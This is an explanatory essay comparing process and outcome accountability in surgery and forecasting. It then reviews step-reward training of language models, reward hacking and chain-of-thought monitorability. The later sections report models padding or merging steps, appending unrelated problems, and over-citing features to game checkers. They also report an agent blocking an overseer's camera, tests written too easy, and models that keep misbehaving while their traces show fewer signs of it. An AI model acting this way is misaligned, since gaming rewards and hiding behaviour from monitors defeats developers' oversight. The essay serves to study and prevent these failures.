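Hospital 5 shows how a process score can miss an improvement. It scored zero before the checklist, when staff never confirmed the patient's identity aloud or counted the sponges. Afterwards they did both for more than 85 per cent of patients, but the hospital scored zero again because they never formally checked the patient's airway, another of the six measures. The share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30 to 96 per cent, and infections at the site of the operation fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. Earlier trials had shown that well-timed antibiotics prevent such infections. An overseer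 who looked only at the combined score would have concluded that nothing had changed at the hospital that improved most. Scoring each step separately and giving most attention to those with good evidence behind them is safer.

### Ten months of answering for process

Forecasting allows a stronger test than surgery because researchers can randomly assign people to different rules and score every result. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, group forecasts were most accurate when people were held accountable for accuracy and least accurate when they were held accountable for process. Accuracy fell in between when they were held accountable for both.

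Half of the process score came from behaviour that had predicted accuracy in earlier years. The researchers explained the general method to the forecasters but did not say which behaviours counted, so that half of the score was harder to game. Every month, forecasters received their process scores or examples of good reasoning. The researchers assured them that bad luck on a question would not lower their process score.

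Another group was not held accountable for either process or accuracy, and did much worse. Its Brier score was 0.41 (lower is better), compared with 0.33 for the process group and 0.28 for the accuracy group. If we take the 0.41 at face value, accountability for process achieved about 60 per cent of the improvement that accountability for accuracy did. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the group with no accountability along with the others. They recruited its members through press coverage, put them on a separate website and gave them no training. Lack of training probably doesn't explain their poor score, since an untrained group held accountable for accuracy scored 0.27, but they may have been less committed or less able.

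Individuals in the process and accuracy groups were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season, but the accuracy group did better on later ones. By the end, the difference was roughly 0.04 according to the researchers' model. An experiment that stopped after a few weeks would have found no difference between the groups.

More people also dropped out of the process group. Among forecasters working alone, 78 per cent of the process group stayed, compared with 86 per cent of the accuracy group. If the least committed people left, the process group ended up with slightly better forecasters, and the true gap may be larger than the measured one.

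Box-ticking does not seem to explain the result. Forecasters could mark which recommended practices they had used, and these marks predicted accuracy equally well in all three groups. If the process group had marked practices without doing the work, its marks should have predicted accuracy less well. The process group may instead have explored too little. People judged on process have a reason to keep following a recommended practice after it stops working, while people judged on accuracy have a reason to drop it.

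Process accountability did make people's reasoning more useful to others. The process group's comments persuaded more readers to change their forecasts, and in all groups about 85 per cent of these changes were improvements. Readers also rated the process group's comments as more useful, but most of that advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for the comments' length and the number of practices marked.

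Answering for both accuracy and process was a good compromise. Individuals who did so were about as accurate as those who answered only for accuracy, and their comments were nearly as persuasive as those of the process group. The researchers tried only an equal weighting, so a different one might do better.

### Why laboratory experiments favoured process

Most earlier experiments had found the opposite. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews studies in which people who had to explain how they reached a decision searched for information more thoroughly, gave better-calibrated probabilities and were less likely to keep investing in failing projects. Psychologists suggested that people under pressure to get results become anxious and rigid and receive no guidance on how to do better.

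Two experiments were exceptions. In one, holding people accountable for outcomes reduced their performance on simple analytical tasks but improved it on tasks that required judging a whole pattern. In the other, people who had to justify their procedure were more easily swayed by a decoy, an inferior option that makes a similar one look more attractive.

The laboratory experiments and the forecasting tournament differed in ways that could explain the conflict. Most of the experiments lasted a single session, too short for people to learn from their results. The forecasters had ten months and as many as 137 questions, and those held accountable for accuracy received a new score about three times a month. The right method also stayed the same throughout the laboratory experiments. World politics keeps changing, so forecasters could gain by adjusting their methods.

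Another difference is that participants in most of the laboratory experiments did not know which procedures the evaluator would approve of, so their safest course was to think carefully and prepare for any objection. Patil and colleagues point out that employees usually know what their organisation considers good procedure, so they can satisfy it without thinking hard. A published scoring guide may therefore remove the uncertainty that made process accountability work in the laboratory.

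The tone of the experiments may have mattered too. People held accountable for their process usually expected an interview about their reasoning, which suggests that someone values their opinion. Those held accountable for outcomes often got only a bonus for good results. An organisation that imposes a procedure because it does not trust its staff would suggest that it does not value their opinion.

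These differences help to predict where each system will work. Holding people accountable for results works only when those results are frequent enough to learn from. Suppose a surgeon performs 300 operations a year with a 0.7 per cent risk of death. She will lose about two patients a year, and a colleague who is twice as dangerous will lose about four. In roughly one year out of four, the more dangerous surgeon will by chance have no more deaths than the safer one. A hospital cannot rely on annual death counts to judge individual surgeons, so it has good reason to check steps, provided that research on many patients has shown that those steps help.

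Chang and colleagues suggest that process accountability may also work best where coordination matters most or where standard practice is closely tied to results. Parts of surgery fit that description. For example, counting sponges is a good way to avoid leaving one inside a patient, and the best way to count them does not change from month to month.

### Three signs of box-ticking

#### Full compliance and flat results

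In Ontario, reported compliance was near 100 per cent but deaths did not clearly change, which is a typical warning sign of box-ticking. Results can also stay flat because the step does not work or because people were already taking it. To distinguish between these explanations, an overseer needs to know what people actually do before and after the rule.

| Explanation | Recorded compliance | Observed compliance | Results |
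|---|---|---|---|
| Box-ticking | High | Low | Flat |
| The step does not work | High | High | Flat |
| People already took the step | High | High before the rule too | Flat |
| The step works | High | Higher than before the rule | Better |

Results can also seem to show no improvement because there are too few of them. Before drawing any conclusion, the overseer should work out how large an improvement would have to be to show up in the data.

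#### Records that exceed observation

The most direct test is to watch a random sample of the work and compare it with the records. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, using video of 45 operations at a Copenhagen hospital where a nurse ticks off 28 items on a computer. The records showed 89 per cent of the items as completed, but the video showed 47 per cent. At least 47 per cent of the ticks were therefore for items that nobody had said aloud at the right time. The pause before the incision, which covers eight items, typically lasted about 40 seconds.

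Other hospitals have similar gaps. Rennie, Soenens and colleagues studied the same pause in 212 procedures on blood vessels in Belgium (*Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR*, 2026). Staff reported completing 95.5 per cent of the items, but video showed that they completed 46.8 per cent. More experienced surgeons were less likely to start the pause and less thorough when they did. At the hospital in *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading*, patient notes indicated 100 per cent compliance, but direct observation found 3.5 per cent. Compliance rose to 63 per cent after the hospital redesigned the process with its staff and kept observing them.

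Some of these gaps come from strict scoring. Møller and colleagues counted an item only if someone said it aloud, so a nurse who silently checked the patient's allergies got no credit. But the staff had agreed to be filmed and may have been more careful than usual. In *Mining the Gap*, Turley and Brindle (2026) explain that self-reports overstate compliance even when nobody means to deceive, because the person who records it belongs to the team and may be under pressure to report good figures.

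Observation also shows which steps staff skip. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) reports on 294 operations at five British hospitals. Teams attempted the pause before the incision in 87 per cent of operations, but the final check before the patient left the room in only 9 per cent. A step that nearly everyone skips may come at a bad moment, and the organisation might do better to move it than to insist that staff tick the box.

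#### Scores that no longer separate good from bad

In the example of the 1,000 analysts, those who cited a past case were 20 points more accurate than the others before the rule and 7 points more accurate afterwards. An agency can look for such a change by measuring how well the step predicts accuracy, once before it announces the rule and again a year later. Developers can make the same comparison when they train a model on step scores.

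A weaker relationship does not always mean box-ticking. If the other 700 analysts really had learned to use past cases, the advantage would also have shrunk, but overall accuracy would have risen. And if everyone scores close to 100 per cent, the scores vary too little to predict anything. Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported compliance of 99 or 100 per cent in early 2013, so nobody could have identified the careful ones from their scores. Observers can still find differences that records don't show. At the five British hospitals, the share of pauses in which the team communicated all the required information ranged from 15 to 83 per cent.

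## Rewarding steps when training a model

A model rewarded for its reasoning steps can learn to satisfy the checker without reasoning any better. Developers still want step rewards because rewarding only the final answer leaves much of the information in each attempt unused.

In one common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts each problem several times and the algorithm compares the rewards. Each attempt gets an "advantage":

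advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose one of four attempts is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Training then makes every word of the right attempt more likely and every word of the others less likely, including the words in their correct steps.

In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often rewarding steps according to the final answer rewards wrong steps or penalises right ones. They took 1,000 maths solutions from a model with 8 billion parameters and had a language model judge each step. In solutions with a right answer, 18 per cent of the steps were wrong but would have been rewarded. In solutions with a wrong answer, half the steps were right but would have been penalised.

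Answer rewards also provide no training signal when every attempt fails, because all the advantages are then zero. If a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, 16 attempts will all fail with probability 0.99¹⁶, or 85 per cent. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found in *VeriGate* that a model with 1.5 billion parameters earned no reward on 46 per cent of the problems in MATH and 83 per cent of those in a harder set. After one pass of training, the figures were still 40 and 78 per cent.

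Step rewards can reinforce the correct early steps of a failed attempt and discourage the mistake that follows, even when no attempt reaches the right answer.

### Can final answers teach as much?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that answer rewards may contain nearly as much information as step rewards. A shopper can often work out prices from totals. If tea and cake cost £5, tea and soup £6, and cake and soup £7, then tea costs £2, cake £3 and soup £4. Given the total reward for many attempts, an algorithm can likewise look for step rewards that add up to those totals, then train on these estimates as if someone had labelled the steps.

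Their theorem limits how far these estimates can mislead. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the error in the estimated value of a new model is at most

*k* √(*H*³*C* log(*M*/*δ*) / *n*)

Here *k* is a constant, *H* the number of steps, *n* the number of attempts and *M* the number of reward functions the algorithm considers. The coverage measure *C* is the largest factor by which the new model takes any step more often than the model that produced the data. Doubling the number of steps therefore requires up to eight times as many attempts for the same guarantee. Earlier analyses compared whole attempts instead of single steps, which can make the number of attempts needed grow exponentially.

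The theorem has three conditions, and each is hard to meet when training language models.

1. The data must cover the steps that the new model will take. A shopper can't work out the price of wine if nobody has bought any. In a language model, each step depends on all the text before it, and two long attempts rarely contain the same text. If only identical text counts as the same situation, *C* can be enormous. The guarantee then says little, though guarantees for step rewards rely on coverage too.
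2. The true reward function must be among those the algorithm considers.
3. The total must be the sum of the step rewards that the developer cares about. If a solution with a flawed step still gets full marks for its answer, the totals can show which steps lead to right answers but not which steps are sound.

The theorem therefore covers only training models to get right answers, not training them to reason soundly. Even for right answers, "no harder" allows large differences in practice, because it ignores factors that grow with the number of steps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives such a factor, compatible with the theorem, for learning to verify solutions of *n* steps. Without step labels, a verifier has to infer which step was wrong, which takes about *n*/ln *n* times as many examples, or 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times for 100.

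Needing 6.7 times as many examples adds a lot of work if an expert has to judge every solution, but very little if the developer has an answer key.

Jia and colleagues also prove that, when turning answer rewards into step rewards, using the chance of success after a step as its reward can lead to a worse model. Labels from sampled continuations measure this chance. It is safer to reward the step's advantage, which is how much the step changes the chance of success. For example, if a step lowers a model's chance of solving a problem from 90 to 80 per cent, rewarding the chance of success gives this harmful step 0.8, while rewarding the change gives it −0.1.

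### Splitting and merging steps

The simplest way to turn step scores into a reward is to average them. If a solution has two steps and the second is wrong, its average is 0.5. If the model adds eight trivial steps such as "2 + 3 = 5", nine of the ten steps are right and the average rises to 0.9, even though the answer is still wrong.

Multiplying the scores instead penalises long solutions, so a model can raise its reward by writing the whole solution as a single step.

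In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) saw models learn both tricks. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems, using a process reward model that explains its judgment of each step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. They tried several ways of turning the reward model's output into a reward.

| Reward | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| 40% share of steps judged right, 60% verdict | Split simple operations into many steps |
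| Credit for each step, divided by the number of steps | Put the whole solution in one step |
| Credit only for right steps in accepted solutions, blame only for wrong steps in rejected ones | Add more and more steps |
| Verdict alone, with no rules on format | Append an unrelated problem that it could solve |

Under the first reward, a problem that took the model 19 steps early in training took 39 steps later. The last trick was the most damaging, because the reward model gave the appended problem full marks while accuracy on the real problems fell almost to zero. Format rules, such as allowing only one final answer and nothing after it, stopped this.

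With those rules, the verdict alone was a good reward. The model averaged 47.4 per cent on six maths tests, compared with 43.9 per cent for a model rewarded by the answer key. On three of the tests, the reward model that explained its judgments did much better (41.1 per cent) than one that labelled steps without explanation (34.0) or one that gave only a verdict (33.5). Reading the steps carefully seems to have helped more than adding up their scores. However, two of those three tests have only 30 questions each.

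Training with the third reward in the table gave the best result, 44.0 per cent on the same three tests, but it also led the model to add unnecessary steps when nothing penalised them. A step reward can therefore work, but its designers have to find and remove the ways a model can exploit it.

Majority voting, which works well for choosing answers, also failed as a reward. Rahman and colleagues rewarded the model for agreeing with the most common of its 16 answers. This worked at first, but after 150 training steps the model had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

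The Chinese company DeepSeek decided against using process reward models to train R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. Its technical report gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is right, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a learned reward model invites reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing and complicates training. DeepSeek accepted that these models are good at ranking finished answers, but judged their benefit in large-scale training too small to justify the extra computing.

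### A task where the true reasons are known

Researchers usually can't measure how far a model has hacked a step reward, because they have no exact measure of good reasoning to compare the reward with. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task that has such a measure. A set of rules determines whether an AI agent may take an action, based on ten features such as the tool it is trying to use and its level of authorisation. A model has to explain each decision by naming the features that led to it.

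A program can go through all 124,416 combinations of features. For each decision, it finds every smallest set of features that settles the decision regardless of the others. For example, if a rule blocks all guest users from the payment tool, the level of authorisation and the tool settle the decision, and also citing the agent's past violations is unnecessary.

The true score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of cited features that matter, and recall, the share of a sufficient set of features that the explanation cites. Suppose three features settle a decision. An explanation that cites just those three scores 1. One that cites eight features, including those three, has a recall of 1 but a precision of 3/8, so it scores 0.55. Explanations lose marks for being too long or for stating the wrong decision.

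Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven imperfect checkers, most of them modelled on shortcuts that developers take:

- The answer-only checker looks at the decision and ignores the reasons.
- The sufficiency checker asks whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision.
- The recall checker counts how many of the necessary features the explanation cites.
- The noisy checker misreads each feature at random with a fixed probability.
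- The coarse checker can't tell similar features apart.
- The outdated checker is missing one of the rules.
- The last checker uses a language model to read the explanation.

Before training, the researchers tested the checkers on explanations of known quality, some precise, some padded and some wrong. The selection error is how often a checker prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half an error. They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps against each checker. They also scored every explanation with the exact measure, but did not use those scores in training. The model's true quality at the start was 0.731.

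| Checker used as the reward | Selection error | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact measure | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Coarse | 3% | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated | 2–4% | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Noisy (5% of features) | 4% | 0.821 |
| Language model | 9% | 0.865 |
| Recall | 13% | 0.692 |
| Noisy (15% of features) | 14% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Sufficiency | 21% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Noisy (30% of features) | 31% | 0.641 |
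| Answer only | 50% | 0.714 |

(Where there are two figures for quality, they come from separate runs.)

In the first sufficiency run, the checker's score ended at 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. A developer who saw only the reward would have thought training was going very well. The model had learned to cite more features, 7.5 on average by the end of this run and 8.6 by the end of the other. Its explanations used slightly fewer words, so a length limit would not have caught the padding. The recall checker led to the same behaviour.

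In the run that rewarded only the final answer, every attempt soon stated the right decision and got full marks. The scores were then all the same, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Its true quality fell slightly, but the drop is within the margin of error.

Random mistakes gave the model no trick to learn. But misreading 15 per cent of features affects 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 per cent, of explanations with ten features, so much of what the model learned was noise.

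The coarse and outdated checkers were often wrong about how good an explanation was but usually right about which of two was better. GRPO relies mostly on the comparison, because it scores each attempt relative to the others. Subtracting 0.3 from every attempt's reward, for example, leaves all the advantages unchanged.

The model trained with a language-model judge, a version of Claude Haiku, did as well as those trained on the exact measure, though this was a single run. The researchers had informally expected the model to exploit the judge, which scored the untrained model's explanations 0.884 on average when their true quality was 0.731. The audit suggested otherwise, because the judge seldom preferred the worse explanation.

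### Auditing a checker before training

In these runs, the audit predicted which checkers would do harm better than the size of their scoring errors did. Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the relationship as

loss of true quality ≈ *β* × selection error × share of training steps that teach something

where the loss is relative to training on the exact measure. They estimate *β* at 1.81 for checkers that overrate explanations and 0.77 for those that underrate them. With a selection error of 20 per cent and half the training steps teaching something, the expected loss is 0.18 for an overrating checker and 0.08 for an underrating one. An overrating checker does more damage because it rewards a trick that the model can learn, whereas an underrating one mostly wastes good attempts. A developer who can't build an accurate checker should therefore prefer a strict one.

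The researchers fitted this formula after the first set of runs, and its values did not replicate in a second set with different software, models and settings, where the estimates of *β* were 0.57 and 0.18. The sufficiency checker reduced true quality in all ten new runs, clearly in seven, but the loss was 0.02 to 0.10 instead of the original 0.22. The researchers tested several explanations for the smaller loss, and none accounted for it. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size.

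The experiments also used only small models (at most 4 billion parameters) and one kind of task. That task, naming the features behind a rule, is far simpler than proving a theorem. A more capable model might also find tricks that the audit's examples don't include. When the researchers trained on 14 real access policies instead of invented ones, the task was so easy that most training steps taught the model nothing, so they could not measure any damage.

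The real policies showed that a high overall score can hide a model's tendency to cite too many features. The model trained on the sufficiency checker still cited nearly every feature, and its precision tied for the lowest of all the models tested. It still had the highest combined score because most of the features in those policies happened to matter.

A developer can run the same kind of audit for maths without an exact measure. The audit needs a few dozen problems, each with four solutions: a short correct one, a wrong one padded with trivial steps, one with all its steps merged, and one with a right answer but a false step. If the planned reward is often higher for the padded solution than for the short correct one, training with that reward is likely to produce padding.

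### Combining step checks with answer checks

If a wrong answer always scores zero, a model gains no reward by padding its reasoning. In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 only if the final answer matched the answer key and a language model judged the derivation sound. They trained two models this way and tested them on seven sets of maths and science questions.

| How the reward was decided | 8B model | 14B model |
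|---|---|---|
| A program compares the answer with the key | 35.0% | 39.1% |
| A language model compares the answer with the key | 37.1% | 43.2% |
| A language model checks the answer and the derivation | 41.7% | 47.1% |

Checking the derivation added about four points for both models. Replacing the program that compared answers with a language model that compared them more flexibly added about as much for the larger model. Developers should therefore make sure their answer check works before they add a step check.

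Checking derivations did not always help. On SuperGPQA, a broad science test, it lowered the larger model's score from 41.3 to 31.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues call the improvements consistent and do not explain this fall.

The language model that checked the derivations caught only 46 per cent of the flaws in a set of solutions with right answers but flawed derivations, chosen because they were hard to judge. A weak checker can still help in this design because a flawed derivation that it misses is rewarded only if the answer is correct. Answer-only training would have given that solution the full reward anyway. The main risk is that the checker rejects sound derivations and so discourages good reasoning.

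This design doesn't help when every attempt has a wrong answer, since all the rewards are still zero. VeriGate addresses this by using step scores when all the attempts are wrong and only the answer check otherwise. Agrawal and colleagues tested two ways of using the step scores, with and without this gate. The table shows their results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over six maths tests. The same model scored 24.8 per cent when rewarded only for answers.

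| Use of step scores | On every problem | Only when all answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied into one reward for the whole solution | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Separate credit for each step | 21.7% | 27.8% |

Without the gate, both ways of using step scores did worse than rewarding answers alone, and multiplying the scores more than halved the model's accuracy. A model with 7 billion parameters changed much less, losing about one point with multiplied step scores and gaining 1.6 points with VeriGate.

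Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of about 20 and 12 per cent for the two models, but these are averages of relative gains, which exaggerate small changes on hard tests. The gains are 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points, and two thirds of the smaller model's gain comes from a single competition test. An improved version of answer-only training reached 26.6 per cent on the same six tests, so VeriGate led the best simple alternative by only about one point.

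A second reward model can help detect reward hacking. On a set of hard problems, the model trained on multiplied step scores received 0.51 from the reward model used in its training, but only 0.03 from another. The VeriGate model received 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Both trained models got under 2 per cent of answers right, so the higher training score had not come from better answers. Comparing two reward models requires no human labels, but it misses hacks that raise the scores from both.

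VeriGate may let a model earn more credit just by adding steps to a solution, because it credits each step with the sum of its score and the scores of all later steps. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a model gains nothing by raising all the step scores for a problem equally, but their proof doesn't cover adding steps to one attempt.

#### Mixing the two rewards

Developers can also reward a weighted average of step and answer scores. Palandye, Glick and Kaul tried this in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), using a model of only 0.5 billion parameters on school maths problems. Their step reward was the share of steps that matched the calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

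| Weight on steps | Right answers | Logically valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |
| 0 (answers only) | 53.8% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 49.3% | not reported |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | not reported |
| 0.9 | 61.1% | 60% |
| 1 (steps only) | 63.7% | 22% |

Rewarding only steps produced the most correct answers but the least valid reasoning. The model trained this way wrote long solutions that repeated steps and contradicted themselves. The paper's abstract says that this model's steps were more valid, but the paper's results contradict that. Giving the answer a small weight in the reward lowered accuracy by less than three points and made the reasoning much better. Similarly, forecasters held accountable for both accuracy and process were nearly as accurate as those held accountable for accuracy alone.

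The figures for valid reasoning come from only 45 questions, so 22 per cent is ten solutions. The accuracy comparison also favours step rewards, because the step reward used a full worked solution while the answer reward used one number. For harder problems, where several methods work, rewarding steps that match a reference solution would penalise good solutions that use a different method.

#### Limiting what steps can earn

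Xie, Zhao and colleagues kept the answer reward and added a limited bonus or penalty for individual steps. For each problem, they had GPT-5 compare right and wrong solutions and list good moves and common mistakes. During training, a language model matched each item on the list to a step. All items of one kind shared a fixed total of points, so writing more steps did not increase the points available. The algorithm then compared each step's score with the scores of the same-numbered step in other attempts.

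Averaged over six maths tests, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 72.5 per cent with these step rewards and 67.3 per cent with a strong form of answer-only training. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 75.8 and 72.3 per cent respectively. When the researchers used such lists to give each solution a single overall score, the smaller model averaged 69.0 per cent. It also repeatedly corrected and rechecked earlier steps in 48 per cent of its solutions to one competition, compared with 27 per cent when trained with separate step rewards.

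Small design choices can still undermine this method. When Xie and colleagues stopped comparing steps across attempts, the model began to put all its reasoning into one step, as in ScalePRM, and its average score fell to 56.8 per cent.

### Rewarding rigorous proofs

Many proof problems have no final answer to check, so a reward has to come from the reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and a verifier to score each whole proof. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scores 0. The proof-writing model gets no separate credit for individual steps, so splitting a proof into more steps doesn't increase its reward.

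Shao and colleagues trained the verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored. At first it was rewarded just for predicting the right score, so it could earn the full reward for rejecting a flawed proof while reporting faults that weren't there. They then added a second model to check whether each reported fault was real and justified the score. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before.

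The proof writer also had to assess its own work. Its reward, provided it followed the required format, was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

The self-assessment scored well only if it predicted the verifier's score and described the faults correctly. For a fundamentally flawed proof, the model received a reward of up to 0.24 if it identified and explained the flaw, and 0 if it called the proof perfect. For a proof with minor gaps, the reward was up to 0.62 for an accurate assessment and at most 0.50 for calling the proof perfect. The best strategy was to find and fix the faults before finishing, which received a reward of 1.

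As the proof writer improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, so the verifier has to improve too. Shao and colleagues had the verifier examine each new proof many times and used the second model to confirm the faults it found. If enough reports confirmed the lowest score, the proof got that score, and if the checks found no real fault, it got 1. The researchers sent unclear cases to human experts or dropped them from the data. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

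The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own verifier. Producing the proofs took a lot of computing. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and improved the best for up to 16 rounds.

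These results show that rewarding the quality of reasoning can produce a model that is very strong at mathematics, at least when the developers keep improving the checker. How much the reward contributed is unclear, because Shao and colleagues did not train a comparable model without it.

### Giving up performance for safety

The designs above aim to raise accuracy, but MONA ("myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval") uses step rewards mainly to prevent harmful plans. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in a 2025 paper. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it, so a model can learn to take an early action only because it makes cheating possible later. MONA credits each action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's advance judgment of whether the action is a good idea.

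In one MONA experiment, an agent in a simple grid world is supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera is supposed to stop it after that. An agent trained in the ordinary way learned to block the camera with a box and push in more boxes for extra reward. Blocking the camera earns no reward by itself, so the agent learned to do it only because of the later rewards. MONA did not credit actions with later rewards, and the agent trained with it pushed in one box as intended. In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy, while MONA did not.

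Uesato and colleagues made a similar argument in 2022 about assistants that manipulate their users' preferences, but did not test it with experiments. MONA provides some evidence for it, though only from small, simple tasks.

The same protection stops a MONA agent from learning a good long-term strategy from its results if the overseer doesn't see why the first move helps. In chess, for example, an overseer who did not understand a sacrifice would give it a low rating, and the agent would never find out that the sacrifice wins the game. The better the overseer is at judging what a step will lead to, the less performance MONA loses.

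MONA therefore makes most sense where an undetected trick would do serious harm and an overseer can judge each action well enough for the agent to remain useful. For a maths problem with a reliable answer key, giving up the information in the final result has little benefit.

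## Deciding whether to reward a model's private reasoning

DeepSeek rewarded its proof-writing model for the proof it submitted and for its assessment of that proof. Most current models also write a reasoning trace before submitting an answer, and developers have to decide whether to show the grader that trace too.

A proof is a finished product, so a reader who checks every line and finds the argument valid doesn't need to know how the model found it, just as nobody needs to see a mathematician's scrap paper. Rewarding better proofs may still teach the model tricks, such as the padding and merging of steps seen in training on step scores, but those tricks appear in the text the reader is already checking.

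A trace is useful mainly as evidence. Developers or a second model (a monitor) read it to find out whether the model is cheating on a test or following a hint that its final answer doesn't mention. This works only if there is some reason for the trace to contain such information. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not penalise anything the model writes in its trace, and it reinforces traces that help the model reach a high-reward answer. By contrast, when a user tells a chat model to "think step by step", the steps are part of the reply and have to be as helpful and harmless as the rest of it.

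If its reasoning trace is rewarded, a model can increase its reward by behaving better or just by writing differently. A grader who sees only the text may not be able to tell which has happened. Experiments have found that models rewarded for how their traces look can keep misbehaving while showing fewer signs of it in the trace.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's reasoning trace reflects what actually produced its answer. Monitorability is how well a reader of the trace can predict or detect what the model does. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, explain the difference with long multiplication. A model may use the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down. Its trace is then not completely faithful, but a monitor that can also multiply 2 by 2 can still follow it. A trace can also contain all the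 relevant information in a form that the monitor can't interpret. Guan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, care about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitorability, partly because complete faithfulness may be impossible to measure.

Researchers therefore measure faithfulness indirectly. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested whether a trace helps to predict the model's other decisions. (CoT is short for chain of thought.) For example, the tested model reads one patient's record and says whether the patient has diabetes. Other models then predict what it will say about a similar patient, first without its trace and then with it. The score is

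faithfulness = (accuracy with the trace − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

A trace that raises accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent removes 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, so it scores 33 per cent. The three open models in the study, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, scored between 30 and 38 per cent before further training.

To measure monitorability, OpenAI gives a model a task and asks a monitor a question about what the model did, such as whether a hint changed its answer. The score is the monitor's sensitivity times its specificity, with an adjustment for hints that changed nothing. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of cases and correctly passes 80 per cent of the rest scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, longer reasoning traces were generally easier to monitor, and monitors that read the trace did much better than those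 that saw only actions and answers.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's traces are harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most trace lengths. This is mainly because Astra writes shorter traces, some nearly empty, that leave out information the monitor needs. Most of the gap disappears among longer traces. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct grading pressure on Astra's traces, so keeping graders away from traces is not enough to keep them informative.

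### The accidental exposures of 2026

Guan and colleagues describe OpenAI's policy as avoiding strong optimisation pressure on traces and continuing to measure how monitorable they are. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had accidentally let graders see some traces.

Anthropic reported in April that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the model's reasoning traces in about 8 per cent of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error affected tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and maths problems. In some cases the exposed traces went to preference models, which score response quality. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

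Anthropic's safety case did not depend much on the traces. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's trace gives a complete picture of how the model reasons. It claims only that if a topic doesn't appear legibly in the trace, the model probably isn't doing long step-by-step reasoning about it, because it would have to do that reasoning without writing it down.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also lists an earlier error that exposed fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples for Opus 4.6, and a case with Opus 4 in which Anthropic seems not to have decided whether to keep traces away from graders. Redwood thinks that reading 100 random examples of what the graders received would probably have caught the larger error. If 8 per cent of episodes are faulty, the chance that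 100 random ones are all clean is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. The same audit would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of finding the smaller error.

An automatic test could cover far more episodes. Redwood Research suggests changing only the trace and checking whether the reward changes. It estimates that a process to catch most faulty training tasks would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

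While training several models it later released, OpenAI accidentally let some of the language models that scored attempts read the reasoning traces. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this affected 1.5 per cent of attempts. OpenAI found the error by building a system to detect trace grading and running it on past training. It investigated and found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, published in May, examines the company's account.

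### What OpenAI's evidence can and cannot rule out

OpenAI's two main pieces of evidence were that seeing the trace made no easily measured difference to the scores graders gave, and that the models' monitorability scores stayed roughly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, though not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found the monitorability score unaffected.

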